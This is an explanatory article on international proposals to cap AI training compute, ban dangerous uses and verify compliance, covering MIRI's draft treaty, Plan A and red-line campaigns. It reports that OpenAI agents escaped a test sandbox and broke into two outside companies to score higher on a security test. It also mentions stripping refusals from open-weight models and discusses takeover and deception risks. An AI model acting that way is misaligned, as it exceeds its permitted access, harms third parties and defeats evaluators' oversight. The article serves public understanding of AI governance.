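# Keeping limited AI and banning dangerous uses by international agreement: proposals, triggers and verification

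## What does it mean to keep limited AI and ban the rest?

Proposals to keep limited AI and ban the rest call for international agreements that would let states keep using AI of limited ability but prohibit AI beyond an agreed point. They fall between stopping AI development outright and letting it continue unrestricted. "Low-level AI" here means AI of limited ability and is unrelated to low-level programming. Most of the proposals aim to prevent, or at least postpone, superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all mental tasks. Others concern particular uses of AI, some of which are possible with existing systems.

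### Ceilings, use bans and triggers

People who favour "limits on AI" may have quite different things in mind. A *ceiling* is an agreed upper limit on how capable an AI system may be, or on the computing power used to train it. A *use ban* is a prohibition on applying AI to a stated purpose, whatever the system's general ability. A *trigger* is a measured value or event that, by prior agreement, brings stricter limits into force. Suppose a group of states signs a treaty with one article of each kind:

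> **Article 1.** No party shall train, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. **Article 2.** No party shall allow an AI system to order the launch of a nuclear weapon. **Article 3.** If the parties' joint testing body finds that an AI system can complete half of a fixed set of month-long AI research tasks without human help, the limit in Article 1 falls to 10²⁴ operations after ninety days.

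The treaty and its figures are invented, but they show how much each kind of limit leaves alone.

Article 1 keeps every model below its ceiling legal and doesn't address how people use them. Running the larger models that already exist also stays legal, because the article covers only training. That is a big exception. By 2025, developers had trained an estimated 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4, according to the *Summary*, a short guide to a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence.

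Article 2, by contrast, bans a particular use of AI, whether the system is a crude program from the 1990s or the newest model. Anyone may build AI of any ability and use it for anything else, including other military work such as reading radar data or advising the officer who makes the decision. The ban's weakness is its wording, since an officer who approves whatever the machine recommends has arguably complied.

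Article 3 prohibits nothing when the agreement is signed. If the testing body makes its finding, training runs between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations become illegal, but models of that size trained before the finding can stay in use. A party that thinks present AI is safe but worries about AI built in the next few years might accept this article and refuse a low ceiling now. It would be relying on the test to give warning early enough.

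### Training, inference and chips

Article 1 counts the arithmetic operations in a training run because a developer can work out that number beforehand, when there is not yet a model whose abilities anyone could test.

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or *weights*, plus a program that applies them to an input. *Training* sets the weights. In pre-training, the developer gives the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict each next token, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. *Post-training* then adjusts the weights further to teach the model to follow instructions, work through problems step by step or use tools such as a web browser. *Inference* is running the finished model to get answers or actions, without changing the weights.

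The usual measure of a model's scale is the total number of floating-point operations, or *FLOP*, used to train it. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *AI chips* are processors that perform huge numbers of these steps in parallel. Analysts commonly convert amounts of hardware into *H100-equivalents*, based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs up to 989 trillion FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision typical of AI work.

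AI models differ enormously in how much computation their training takes. Training the small language model EngGPT2 took 5.7 × 10²² FLOP and about 250,000 chip-hours, and cost about €500,000, according to its technical report, *EngGPT2* (2026). Pre-training took 235,000 of those hours and post-training only 4,000. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a hundred times as many, according to an estimate cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about a hundred times as many again, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In mid-2026 it was the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI. The institute finds that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of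 their time, has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

Work on this scale requires many chips at once. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so a single chip would have needed about 240 years. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods would overtake them. Fitting 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP into nine months takes more than 21,000 H100s at their full rated speed, and real runs fall well short of that speed. The EngGPT2 team reached 21 per cent of it in pre-training. Meta used 16,384 H100s for its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so developers normally house them together on very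 fast networks. A building like the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 is hard to hide. It cost $35 billion and had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts.

Running the finished model takes far less computing than training it. gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller version runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes, about what a good laptop has. The larger model uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, and the usual rule of thumb is two operations per active parameter, or about ten billion operations per token. The computing used to train it would therefore be enough to read or write very roughly 500 trillion tokens.

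A frontier model is bigger than gpt-oss-120b and needs several chips or a rack of them to run, and a company with a billion users needs whole data centres for inference alone. Developers use the same fleets for training, inference and research, as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains, so an inspector who sees a full data centre cannot tell which of these is going on. A model's ability also depends on how much inference it uses, as well as on its training. On the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b scored 56 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting and 96 per cent at its highest. The weights were the same at both settings, but at the highest the model wrote out more reasoning before it answered, which takes more inference computing.

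This matters especially for *open-weight models*, whose files anyone can download, copy and run. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that after releasing weights it can neither add safeguards nor revoke access, and that determined attackers could retrain the model to remove its refusals. Its staff tuned the model for biological and cyber misuse and concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. If states agreed on a ceiling later, copies already downloaded would remain in circulation. Scher and colleagues conclude that states must stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, because after that they would have to police inference as well, by more invasive means. Use is harder to police than training, because training can be controlled through scarce chips in conspicuous buildings, while a ban on uses has to cover whatever someone does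 with a file on a single machine.

### What a treaty needs besides a rule

Under the imaginary treaty, a party that suspected a rival of secretly training something larger would have no right to inspect and nobody to complain to. It could only tolerate the suspicion, leave, or start cheating too, so the treaty would probably collapse after the first accusation. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons therefore back their prohibitions with procedures for inspections and complaints. According to MIRI's summary of its fifteen articles, the draft by Scher and colleagues borrows freely from those treaties.

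The first part of that machinery is *verification*, which is how parties check that others are keeping the agreement. Inspectors would monitor large groups of chips, and any party could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The second part is a process for settling disputes and responding to violations. An accused party would have five days to answer an inquiry. A council, made up at first of the United States and China, would rule on the matter and could demand extra monitoring, the surrender of hardware, or sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises narrow cyber or military strikes on facilities building superintelligence.

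A treaty on AI also has to provide for its own revision, because any figure in it will become outdated as developers find ways to do more with less computing. In the MIRI draft, a technical body can revise the figures, its director can change the most urgent ones alone for up to thirty days, and a conference reviews the whole agreement every three years. Withdrawal is harder to handle, because a state might build up chips and expertise under the treaty's protection and then leave, much as North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired the bomb. The draft requires twelve months' notice and lets the remaining parties use that time to make sure the departing state cannot later build superintelligence.

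An agreement that starts and ends on conditions also needs someone to judge whether those conditions have been met. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

### From a draft treaty to the laboratories' own calls

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of the AI developer OpenAI, set out an early version of the idea. It proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect and restrict any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. Models well below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The three did not want a ban, and wrote that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and that even this might fail.

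Later that year, Miotti (2023), of another AI company, Conjecture, drafted a ban as a treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The treaty would cap training compute and require developers to show safeguards above a lower threshold. It is stricter than the imaginary Article 1 because parties would also prohibit possessing and using systems above the cap. Its provisions for verification are weaker than MIRI's, since states would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate in good faith over an agency to check them.

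The idea reached a wide public on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Requirements that must be met before a limit may be loosened are called *relaxation conditions*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign. Tens of thousands of people added their names. The statement can unite such different people partly because it doesn't set a numerical limit or say who would check compliance.

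Scher and colleagues supplied both a month later. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so their working rules cover computation (measured in FLOP), chips and research. They would presume that any unauthorised training over the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. They conceded that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

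In 2026 some of the pressure for limits on AI began to come from the laboratories, largely because of what their own systems could do. In March 2024 Anthropic's best model could handle software tasks that take a person four minutes, and two years later its best model could handle tasks that take twelve hours. By May 2026 its models were writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company adopted. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into two outside companies to score higher on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Soon afterwards an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Researchers feared that AI would soon be designing its successors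 faster than people could check them, and no company wanted to slow down alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

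These appeals have drawn several objections. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes a post in which Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, dismissed the talk of self-improving AI as a "hype train". The proof and the break-ins are hard to attribute to hype, though neither shows that AI can yet build its own successor. The New York legislator Alex Bores complained that OpenAI was working against mandatory outside audits in several US states while its leaders asked for restraint. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected the whole idea: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That is a strong argument against stopping alone, but it works against a mutual limit only if Washington and Beijing have no reliable way to check on each other, or if one of them would rather race anyway.

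## Which AI would be kept, and where would the ceiling lie?

Two rivals have to agree on what each may do before they can check on each other. Most proposals cap the number of operations used in training, and the highest proposed cap is a thousand times the lowest. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the lowest cap. It is also the most detailed proposal, so it shows most clearly which AI people could keep under a ceiling.

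### What the draft treaty would allow

The draft leaves new training runs below 10²² FLOP unrestricted and bans those above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run in between, the developer must report it in advance and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the operations needed. Inspectors from the United States and China must be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The run may use only techniques on an approved list, which keeps developers from using a legal run to try out new methods. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a halt if the model's abilities look worrying.

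The rules for existing AI are much looser. People could keep using models trained before the treaty, whatever their size, and could train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models were above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Two of them come from the Chinese company DeepSeek: V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴, and the reasoning model R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used slightly more, and Grok 4 used about 500 times the 10²⁴ threshold. Developers have published the weights of many such models, so a treaty could not realistically stop people from running them. The 10²³ limit is meant to stop large modifications, which a treaty could prevent because they take a lot of computing.

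Even so, 10²³ FLOP allows a good deal of further training. It is nearly twice what the EngGPT2 team used to build its small model from scratch. An owner could adapt an old model to new work, or remove its refusals, and stay well within the law.

Under these rules, the best general-purpose AI would be whatever existed when the treaty took effect, and new models would be weaker than old ones for some time. The treaty's date therefore matters as much as the figure of 10²⁴ in setting the level of permitted AI. An agreement in mid-2025 would have limited the world to models like Grok 4, while one at the end of 2026 would also include the unreleased system OpenAI used to solve a Millennium Prize problem.

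Narrow applications have their own exemptions. The technical body could authorise training for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety evaluations and other work that its director considers safe, and let such runs exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Research on drug discovery, materials, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. That condition will be hard to apply. A drug-discovery model that reads the whole chemical literature, plans experiments and writes its own analysis code has a narrow purpose but fairly general abilities. Someone would have to rule on such models case by case, and the United States and China could each veto a ruling.

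### Why the limit is so low

Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, and they settle for operations only because a developer can count those before a model exists.

They therefore need to estimate how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence, which nobody has measured. The best forecasting tools available are *scaling laws*, formulas that use the size of a training run to predict how well a model will guess unseen text. In a later post explaining the thresholds, MIRI says these formulas don't help here because a score for guessing text does not translate into a list of abilities, and because they hold only while methods and data stay the same, and both are currently improving fast. MIRI calls its own figure a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP, with the methods and data available when the treaty begins, is not enough to train a superintelligence. It defends choosing a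 low number by comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

Part of the margin allows for gains in training efficiency before a treaty takes effect. The post assumed that this would happen one or two years later, and that the computing needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. On those assumptions, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on the treaty's first day would match one that had needed between 3 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the post was written. That is the range of DeepSeek-V3, R1 and gpt-oss-120b, or somewhat beyond, so a limit that appears to be just below those models would in practice allow models about as capable. MIRI also thought that the computing needed was falling faster than threefold a year.

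The ceiling also depends on the aim. Someone who is mainly worried about unemployment might want it so low that no new model improves on existing ones, since even modest improvements eliminate jobs. MIRI wants only to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, and it hopes that the danger begins above the best existing models. It still recommends a ceiling below those models because it doesn't know how far above them the danger begins.

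The other figures were chosen for more practical reasons. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless, and a hobbyist would not use that much compute by accident. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, according to the same post, which a small company could easily afford but most individuals could not.

States have agreed before to limits below what they already had. The United States and other powers scrapped dozens of large warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and Washington and Moscow each phased out thousands of warheads under the 1991 START treaty. The AI draft would require less, since nobody would have to give up a model.

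The draft's ceiling is nonetheless far stricter than any law on AI. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes how the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and how the US government's AI Diffusion Framework used 10²⁶ to identify the models it wanted to control. California's law on frontier models also starts at 10²⁶. Paperwork and precautions begin at those thresholds, whereas the draft would ban training at 10²⁴, a hundredth of California's threshold. A reader of MIRI's post warned that officials would find this far outside what they are used to discussing, but also suspected that legislators had chosen their thresholds for political convenience.

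Another reader thought the limit much too high, arguing that it may be possible to build superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, about 27 hours on a single H100. In this reader's view, no government could police computing at that scale, so planners should look for a scheme that doesn't depend on doing so. Nothing trained at that scale with known methods has come close to superintelligence. But every ceiling on computing assumes that dangerous AI will keep needing far more hardware than one person can own, and the objection questions that assumption.

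### How long sixteen chips would take

The draft requires any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored site. Smaller groups may stay outside these sites, which leaves open how much training they could do unseen.

A reasonable figure for the useful work an H100 does in training is 40 per cent of its rated speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which gives:

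- 16 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s
- 10²² ÷ 6.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days
- 10²³ takes ten times as long, or six months
- 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, or five years

Scher and colleagues calculate that a training run of 10²² operations would take 7.3 days and one of 10²⁴ would take two years. They assume that the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, and gets half the rated speed. Their figures are safer for planning because a cheater would choose the faster method.

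By either calculation, a small unmonitored cluster could enter the supervised band within weeks. By the faster one, it could use up the allowance for modifying an old model in about ten weeks. Reaching 10²⁴ would take it too long to be worthwhile, but ten such clusters working together could do it in about ten weeks, so the draft forbids owners from networking them.

The limit of 16 is a compromise. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and very few individuals owned that many. A higher limit would make secret training faster, while a lower one would force inspectors to search for equipment that fits in a cupboard. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. MIRI admits that a limit of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

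The rule does little to restrain use. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a follow-up by one of the draft's four authors, puts the weights of the largest open models at about 1,000 gigabytes. So anyone with half a million dollars could run the best open-weight models without supervision. The draft allows this because it treats those models as safe.

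### Three higher ceilings

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international control of AI hardware and found that four give figures: the MIRI draft, a "pause button" plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre (2025). The table's figures for the MIRI draft match the draft's text, and the rest are as Koopmanschap and Barten report them. The last column uses the estimate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip.

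| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed | H100s needed to reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for further training of old models) | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | 320 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given | 3,200 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ | 320,000 |
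| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ | 320,000 |

A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would have stopped none of the training runs publicly known by mid-2026. The largest, Grok 4's, used half that much. This ceiling leaves room for roughly one more doubling, which would take about five months if frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year. Until then, developers would need a licence for anything above 10²⁵ FLOP, and most of the restraint would come from the licensing authority.

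The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* may be stricter than its limit of 10²⁷ total operations. A cluster running at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the rated computing power of about 10,000 H100s, would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations. In nine months it could perform at most 2.4 × 10²⁶, less than half of what Grok 4 took. If the speed limit applies to a whole training cluster, it would therefore rule out the biggest existing models, even though the limit on total operations would not. At Aguirre's 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a cluster could perform 10²⁷ operations in 116 days, so the total is the stricter limit there. For old models, *A Narrow Path* requires a new licence for modifications that increase a model's abilities, whereas the MIRI draft sets a fixed allowance for further training.

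Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that people should keep what he calls "Tool AI". He defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). A system may be strong in one or two of these. A chess program, for example, is highly intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that waits for instructions is general but not autonomous. He wants to prevent high levels of all three together, because that combination allows a machine to replace a person altogether and, beyond human level, to escape control. Developers who built such a system would be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection.

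This line is more intuitive than a count of operations, and it probably explains the purpose of the limits better to citizens and legislators. But when Aguirre wrote in March 2025, autonomy was the property that AI systems most obviously lacked. A year later, Anthropic's best model could carry out software tasks that take a person twelve hours, and could also discuss law or medicine. Such systems have, or nearly have, the combination of properties Aguirre would forbid, yet any of them trained with less than 10²⁷ FLOP could get a licence under his numerical ceiling. An agreement based on his essay would have to decide whether the description or the ceiling takes precedence, and how much independence a system may have and still count as a tool.

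Aguirre's method of counting is more thorough than MIRI's. The MIRI draft counts operations that adjust a model's weights. An appendix to Keep the Future Human also counts the computing used to prepare the data and, if an AI model produced some of that data, the computing behind that model's output. The difference matters because developers often train a small model on answers written by a large one, and much of the large model's ability carries over. The small model might look harmless at 10²³ FLOP under MIRI's count, whereas Aguirre's would add part of the large model's computing to the total. The drawback is that an inspector would have to trace where every dataset came from.

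Plan A sets the ceiling furthest above "low-level AI". It appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its six authors include Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes how the United States and China bring the rest of the world into a deal under which every country declares its computing hardware and all new training temporarily stops. Development then resumes at a controlled pace. The near-total pause comes only around 2035, when AI matches the top human experts at almost all tasks, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*. By then only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

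*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that five well-used years paused at such a high level can reduce the risk of an AI takeover more than ten years paused at a low level, because researchers learn most from systems that resemble the dangerous ones. An early pause may also use up political goodwill and a country's lead over its rivals before they are most needed. The plan's supporters expect any complete pause to collapse eventually, and they want it to have produced useful results by then.

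Plan A also differs from the other proposals in suppressing improvements in algorithms while letting the stock of chips grow. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that total computing power would rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal had collapsed by then, developers could use ten thousand times as much hardware for the suppressed research, and progress would be much faster than if there had never been a deal. The MIRI draft would allow the treaty's council to prevent such a buildup by capping chip production.

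The objection seems serious, and the level itself raises a further difficulty. AI that matches the top experts at almost everything also matches them at AI research, so at Plan A's ceiling only the instruction not to proceed prevents superintelligence. One of the scenario's authors, replying to a critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, conceded that a full halt "might even be better than Plan A". OpenAI recently made a similar proposal for shared limits that move over time, but it doesn't yet name a level.

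### Is today's AI safe to keep?

The draft treaty depends on a judgement that existing models can stay in use. That judgement dates from August 2025, although the text appeared again in July 2026 in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that running existing AIs did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence. MIRI added, when explaining the thresholds, that models might be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons.

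For Scher and colleagues, a model is safe to keep if nobody can use it to get to an AI that humanity would not survive. They accept that AI could cause wars, large cyberattacks and mass unemployment, but think humanity would probably survive these. Barnett, more specifically, would class a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to develop a system that does, or be modified to do either. In 2026, he still held that no existing system met that description.

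Since that judgement, AI systems have proved able to carry out real attacks on computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into two outside companies.

Hacking of this kind probably doesn't make a model catastrophically dangerous by itself, but it weakens both the secrecy of model weights and the electronic monitoring that the treaty relies on. Secrecy matters because a thief who copies a powerful model can run it on a few chips. Scher and colleagues already considered electronic monitoring too insecure to trust without inspectors on site.

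The evidence on AI research is more directly relevant to the premise. MIRI's post already mentioned anecdotal signs that AI was considerably speeding up development inside the companies, as well as OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By May 2026, Anthropic's models were writing most of the code the company adopted. This doesn't make them independent researchers, since writing code to order is far from deciding what to investigate, but it is harder to maintain that they give no substantial help.

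People who want to permit less AI can use Barnett's own definition against his conclusion. If current models substantially speed up the work of building their successors, running them is an activity the treaty is supposed to control. A secret project that could not recruit enough specialists might use AI agents to fill part of the gap. In response, the treaty could allow only models with a record of public use, require companies to keep the strongest ones on their own servers behind filters, or forbid their use for AI research. According to Barnett, inspectors would then have to look for prohibited work among everything a chip does, or verify that it runs only approved models, on small clusters as well as large ones.

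There is still a good case for keeping widely deployed models. The treaty would also outlaw the large experiments in which AI research assistants are most useful, and restrict the human researchers who now supply the ideas and correct the mistakes. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario wanted a blanket ban on creating and deploying new models, and put the chance of disaster under continued research at 98 per cent. Even this person was content to leave widely deployed models in service, arguing that they probably won't cause a loss of human control however anyone combines them. Keeping them also makes the treaty far easier to accept, because companies and the public would lose only future improvements.

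That argument from experience is persuasive for models that many people have used and attacked for months, but not for models that laboratories keep to themselves. OpenAI's agents carried out their July break-ins during the company's own testing. Yet the draft's limits on training treat a model the public has used for a year the same as one that a laboratory finished the week before the treaty took effect. This gives laboratories a reason to finish as many models as possible before the deadline. A list of approved models, each with a minimum period of public use, would remove that incentive and have little effect on ordinary users.

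Deleting existing models would work only for those that companies still hold privately, since nobody can recall an open-weight model. Even then, it would rest partly on trust. Developers routinely make many copies of a model during training, and Barnett points out that no one has found a way to prove that all of them are gone, so a government could delete every copy of its most capable system and still be unable to convince its rival.

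## Which uses would be banned, and what have states agreed so far?

A ceiling on training would leave today's models in service, so it would do little about the harm people can already do with them. Campaigners and diplomats propose to address that harm with *red lines*, which are things that nobody may do with AI, or that no AI may do, under any circumstances. Many have been proposed, but by early December 2026 the only list of banned uses binding on a group of states was the European Union's, which excludes military AI.

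### Uses, capabilities and behaviour

A ban can target a *use* of AI, a *capability* or a *behaviour*. Social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their conduct and treats them better or worse accordingly, is a use. A ban on it is aimed mainly at the authority, which could do the rating with an ordinary model. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon is a capability. A ban on it limits what a model may be able to do, so a developer breaks it by building a model with that ability, even if nobody ever asks the model for such help. An AI system copying itself to another computer without permission is a behaviour. This might happen even if neither the developer nor the user wanted it, so a ban on it amounts to a duty to build and run systems that won't do it.

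These approaches would have very different results if governments applied them to biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already prohibits making such weapons, with or without AI. A capability ban would go further by outlawing any model that gives substantial help with making them, which might include some of the best tools for vaccine research. A rule about behaviour would allow such a model as long as it refuses dangerous requests. This is the least burdensome rule, but it fails for open-weight models because users can remove the refusals.

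The best-known lists mix the three. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists, met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to copy itself or make itself more capable unless people expressly approve and help
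- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

None of these lines bans a use. The line on power concerns what a system does, and the line on weapons concerns what it enables other people to do. The other three describe behaviour, but the words "be able to" make them prohibit even the ability to do it. That difference would matter in a case like that of July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into two companies and showed that they could attack computers without human direction. Under a treaty that banned harmful attacks, OpenAI could keep the underlying model and contain it better, but if the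 treaty banned the ability to carry them out, the company might have to withdraw the model, however well it was contained.

The scientists also proposed that governments register models and training runs above agreed thresholds, and that developers be required to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. A country's companies would get access to world markets only if an international audit found its regulations good enough. A later statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, adds that an international body could in time set standards for verification. These proposals are advice from scientists and do not bind any government.

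The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched in September 2025, has much wider support. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and 11 former heads of state and ministers. It endorses no particular red line, but the organisers offer ten examples, of which six are uses of AI and four are AI behaviours.

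The proposal's division between uses and behaviours is loose. It describes behaviours as what AI systems "can do", which could equally mean capabilities. The ban on systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction is listed under behaviours, as is a ban on building systems that people cannot immediately shut down, which is a rule about design. Large-scale manipulation is listed under uses, but the example covers only systems that demonstrably persuade better than human experts. A government could therefore flood an election with hyper-personalised falsehoods without breaking that rule, as long as its system was no more persuasive than a human expert.

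This does no harm in a campaign, whose purpose is to get governments to negotiate. But a treaty would have to separate the items because each needs different evidence. Inspectors can test a model for a capability, but to catch a banned use they have to find out how people are using the model.

### What came of the deadline

The organisers asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They also proposed a more modest goal for the same date, either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states launching them.

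In early December 2026 there was no agreement on red lines. The organisers had held six workshops in five countries, and the same six worries came up every time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. This is encouraging, but the participants had chosen to attend, and they agreed only on the subjects. The difficulty is deciding where to draw each line. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), The Future Society's report on one of the meetings, cautions that participants did not fully agree on the specific red lines discussed there.

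Governments came closest to agreeing on limits in September. Volker Türk, the UN rights chief, asked the Human Rights Council for agreed limits on AI (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His refusal probably matters more than the declaration, because most of the leading developers are American.

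At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within twelve months, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But the summit's call to action was largely about investment in AI for poorer countries, and participants also proposed shared regional pools of chips. Many governments evidently worry at least as much about being left without AI as about its dangers, and a treaty that contained only prohibitions would offer them little.

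The deadline was always ambitious, because it gave states fifteen months, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the organisers' precedents, took more than a decade to negotiate.

In the meantime, some of the firmest red lines have been set in commercial contracts. The organisers cite a $200 million contract between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their own companies to keep the same limits. These restrictions do ban specific uses, but a contract binds only one customer, who can look for another supplier.

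### What states have adopted

Campaigners often cite the existing texts together as proof that red lines for AI are already here. Their legal force differs a great deal:

| Text | Who is bound | In force? | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU, wherever they are based | Since February 2025, with a further ban since December 2026 | National regulators can investigate and impose fines |
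| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | No one legally | Adopted, but not law | States report on themselves |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | No one legally | A political statement | None |
| Draft rules on autonomous weapons | No one yet; 128 states could adopt them | No; work continues until 2028 | Each state reviews its own weapons |

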